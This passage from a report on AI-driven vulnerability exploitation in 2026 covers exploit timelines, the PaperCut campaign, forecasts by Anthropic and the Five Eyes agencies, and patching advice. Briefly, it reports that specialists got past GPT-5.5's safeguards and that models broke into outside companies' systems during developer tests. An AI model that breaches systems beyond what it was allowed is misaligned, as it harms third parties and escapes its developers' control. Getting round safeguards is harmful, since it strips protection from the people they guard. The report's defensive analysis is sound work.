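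Sometimes even immediate patching would be too late. In October, details of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, leaked before the fix was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that attempts to exploit them reached Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the patch was released. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, wrote that AI makes it easier to build exploits from patches and advisories, but this general observation doesn't establish that AI built these exploits.

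In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quoted a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before the public patch was available, when he knew only "roughly what it was about". Open-source projects often share news of a flaw privately while they prepare a fix, which becomes riskier if a rumour is enough for an attacker's agents to find the flaw.

### Between ability and attack

A model's ability to build exploits doesn't determine how many attacks happen. Safeguards stop or slow some users, though specialists at the AI Security Institute showed with GPT-5.5 that people can get past them. Models have also broken into outside companies' systems during tests by their developers, so they can cause real breaches without a criminal directing them.

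The cost of an exploit matters less than it used to. A $2,000 exploit that gives full control of Windows is cheap for a ransomware gang, but a stolen password may be cheaper. Attackers also still use old flaws. Cisco Talos (2026) found that halfway through 2026, 46% of the actively exploited flaws it was tracking dated from 2025 or earlier. An attacker who can already get in through an old flaw has little reason to pay for a new exploit.

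Criminals still need skill after an exploit works, because they have to stay hidden, find something valuable and turn it into money. The PaperCut agents automated much of the early work, including choosing targets, so the skill required here is falling too. Attacking a well-defended company probably still takes more skill than attacking a school with an exposed print server.

The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence about what Mythos Preview can do. Someone might start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model is as dangerous as Anthropic said. If a dangerous model with restricted access had an 80% chance of causing no visible catastrophe in its first six months, and a much weaker one had a 95% chance, six quiet months would lower that estimate only to about 46%. These percentages are invented, but the estimate will barely move unless a dangerous model would very probably have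 caused a visible disaster by now. A quiet period is better evidence about overall risk, which also depends on safeguards and on what attackers choose to do.

### How the predictions fared

Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. Even counting from the April launch, that period doesn't end until April 2027. Publicly available models with safeguards matched Mythos Preview's results on an AI Security Institute cyber range by July, sooner than Anthropic had forecast. Downloadable models were further behind.

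The sceptics' expectation of little change held up reasonably well until the summer. In April Marcus quoted a friend who thought a public release would bring "some advancements" but nothing exponential. VulnCheck's data for the first half of the year are consistent with that, and Garrity concluded that the impact of AI-assisted discovery had been "real but modest". Google's data for the following two months and the PaperCut campaign fit that expectation less well, though neither has a proven connection to Mythos Preview.

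On 22 June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, wrote that advanced models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). They didn't predict an attack by any date, although news reports that month said they had warned of AI attacks within months. CyberScoop took them to mean that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year, and noted that they cited no classified evidence. GPT-6 Astra's arrival in September supports the agencies' timeline for capabilities. The PaperCut campaign came ten weeks after the warning, but it used a cheap model rather than one of the advanced systems the agencies had in mind.

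The agencies' advice was mostly familiar: expose fewer systems to the internet, replace unsupported software, control who has access, prepare for breaches and patch faster. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has since gone further on patching. According to Garrity, its updated directive calls for fixing the most dangerous flaws within as little as three days.

Few organisations could patch everything at that speed, but they may not have to. Cisco Talos counted about 3,700 flaws with a severity score of 9 or more, and a widely used forecasting system gave 95% of them less than a 5% chance of exploitation. Such forecasts help organisations decide what to patch first, though they could become less reliable if AI makes hard-to-exploit flaws easier to exploit.

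In April, Google Cloud's chief operating officer predicted that attackers would gain first and defenders later. In *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, deSouza (2026) expected a "critical window of risk" while developers fixed existing software, after which AI would eventually make code harder to exploit than ever. So far, the defenders who have benefited are mainly organisations that can repair their own code, such as Mozilla. Hospitals and factories have gained less. Their medical devices and industrial controllers often have to wait for a manufacturer's update or a scheduled shutdown, and until they are updated, any flaw already fixed elsewhere is an N-day on those machines.

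Epoch's forecast is still largely untested. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026, and the N-day study and the PaperCut campaign both support Epoch's argument for faster patching. But VulnCheck's data end in June and Google's in August, before GPT-6 Astra appeared and before open-weight models were expected to catch up with Mythos Preview. A proper test would need counts of successful attacks since then and evidence of how quickly the victims had patched.
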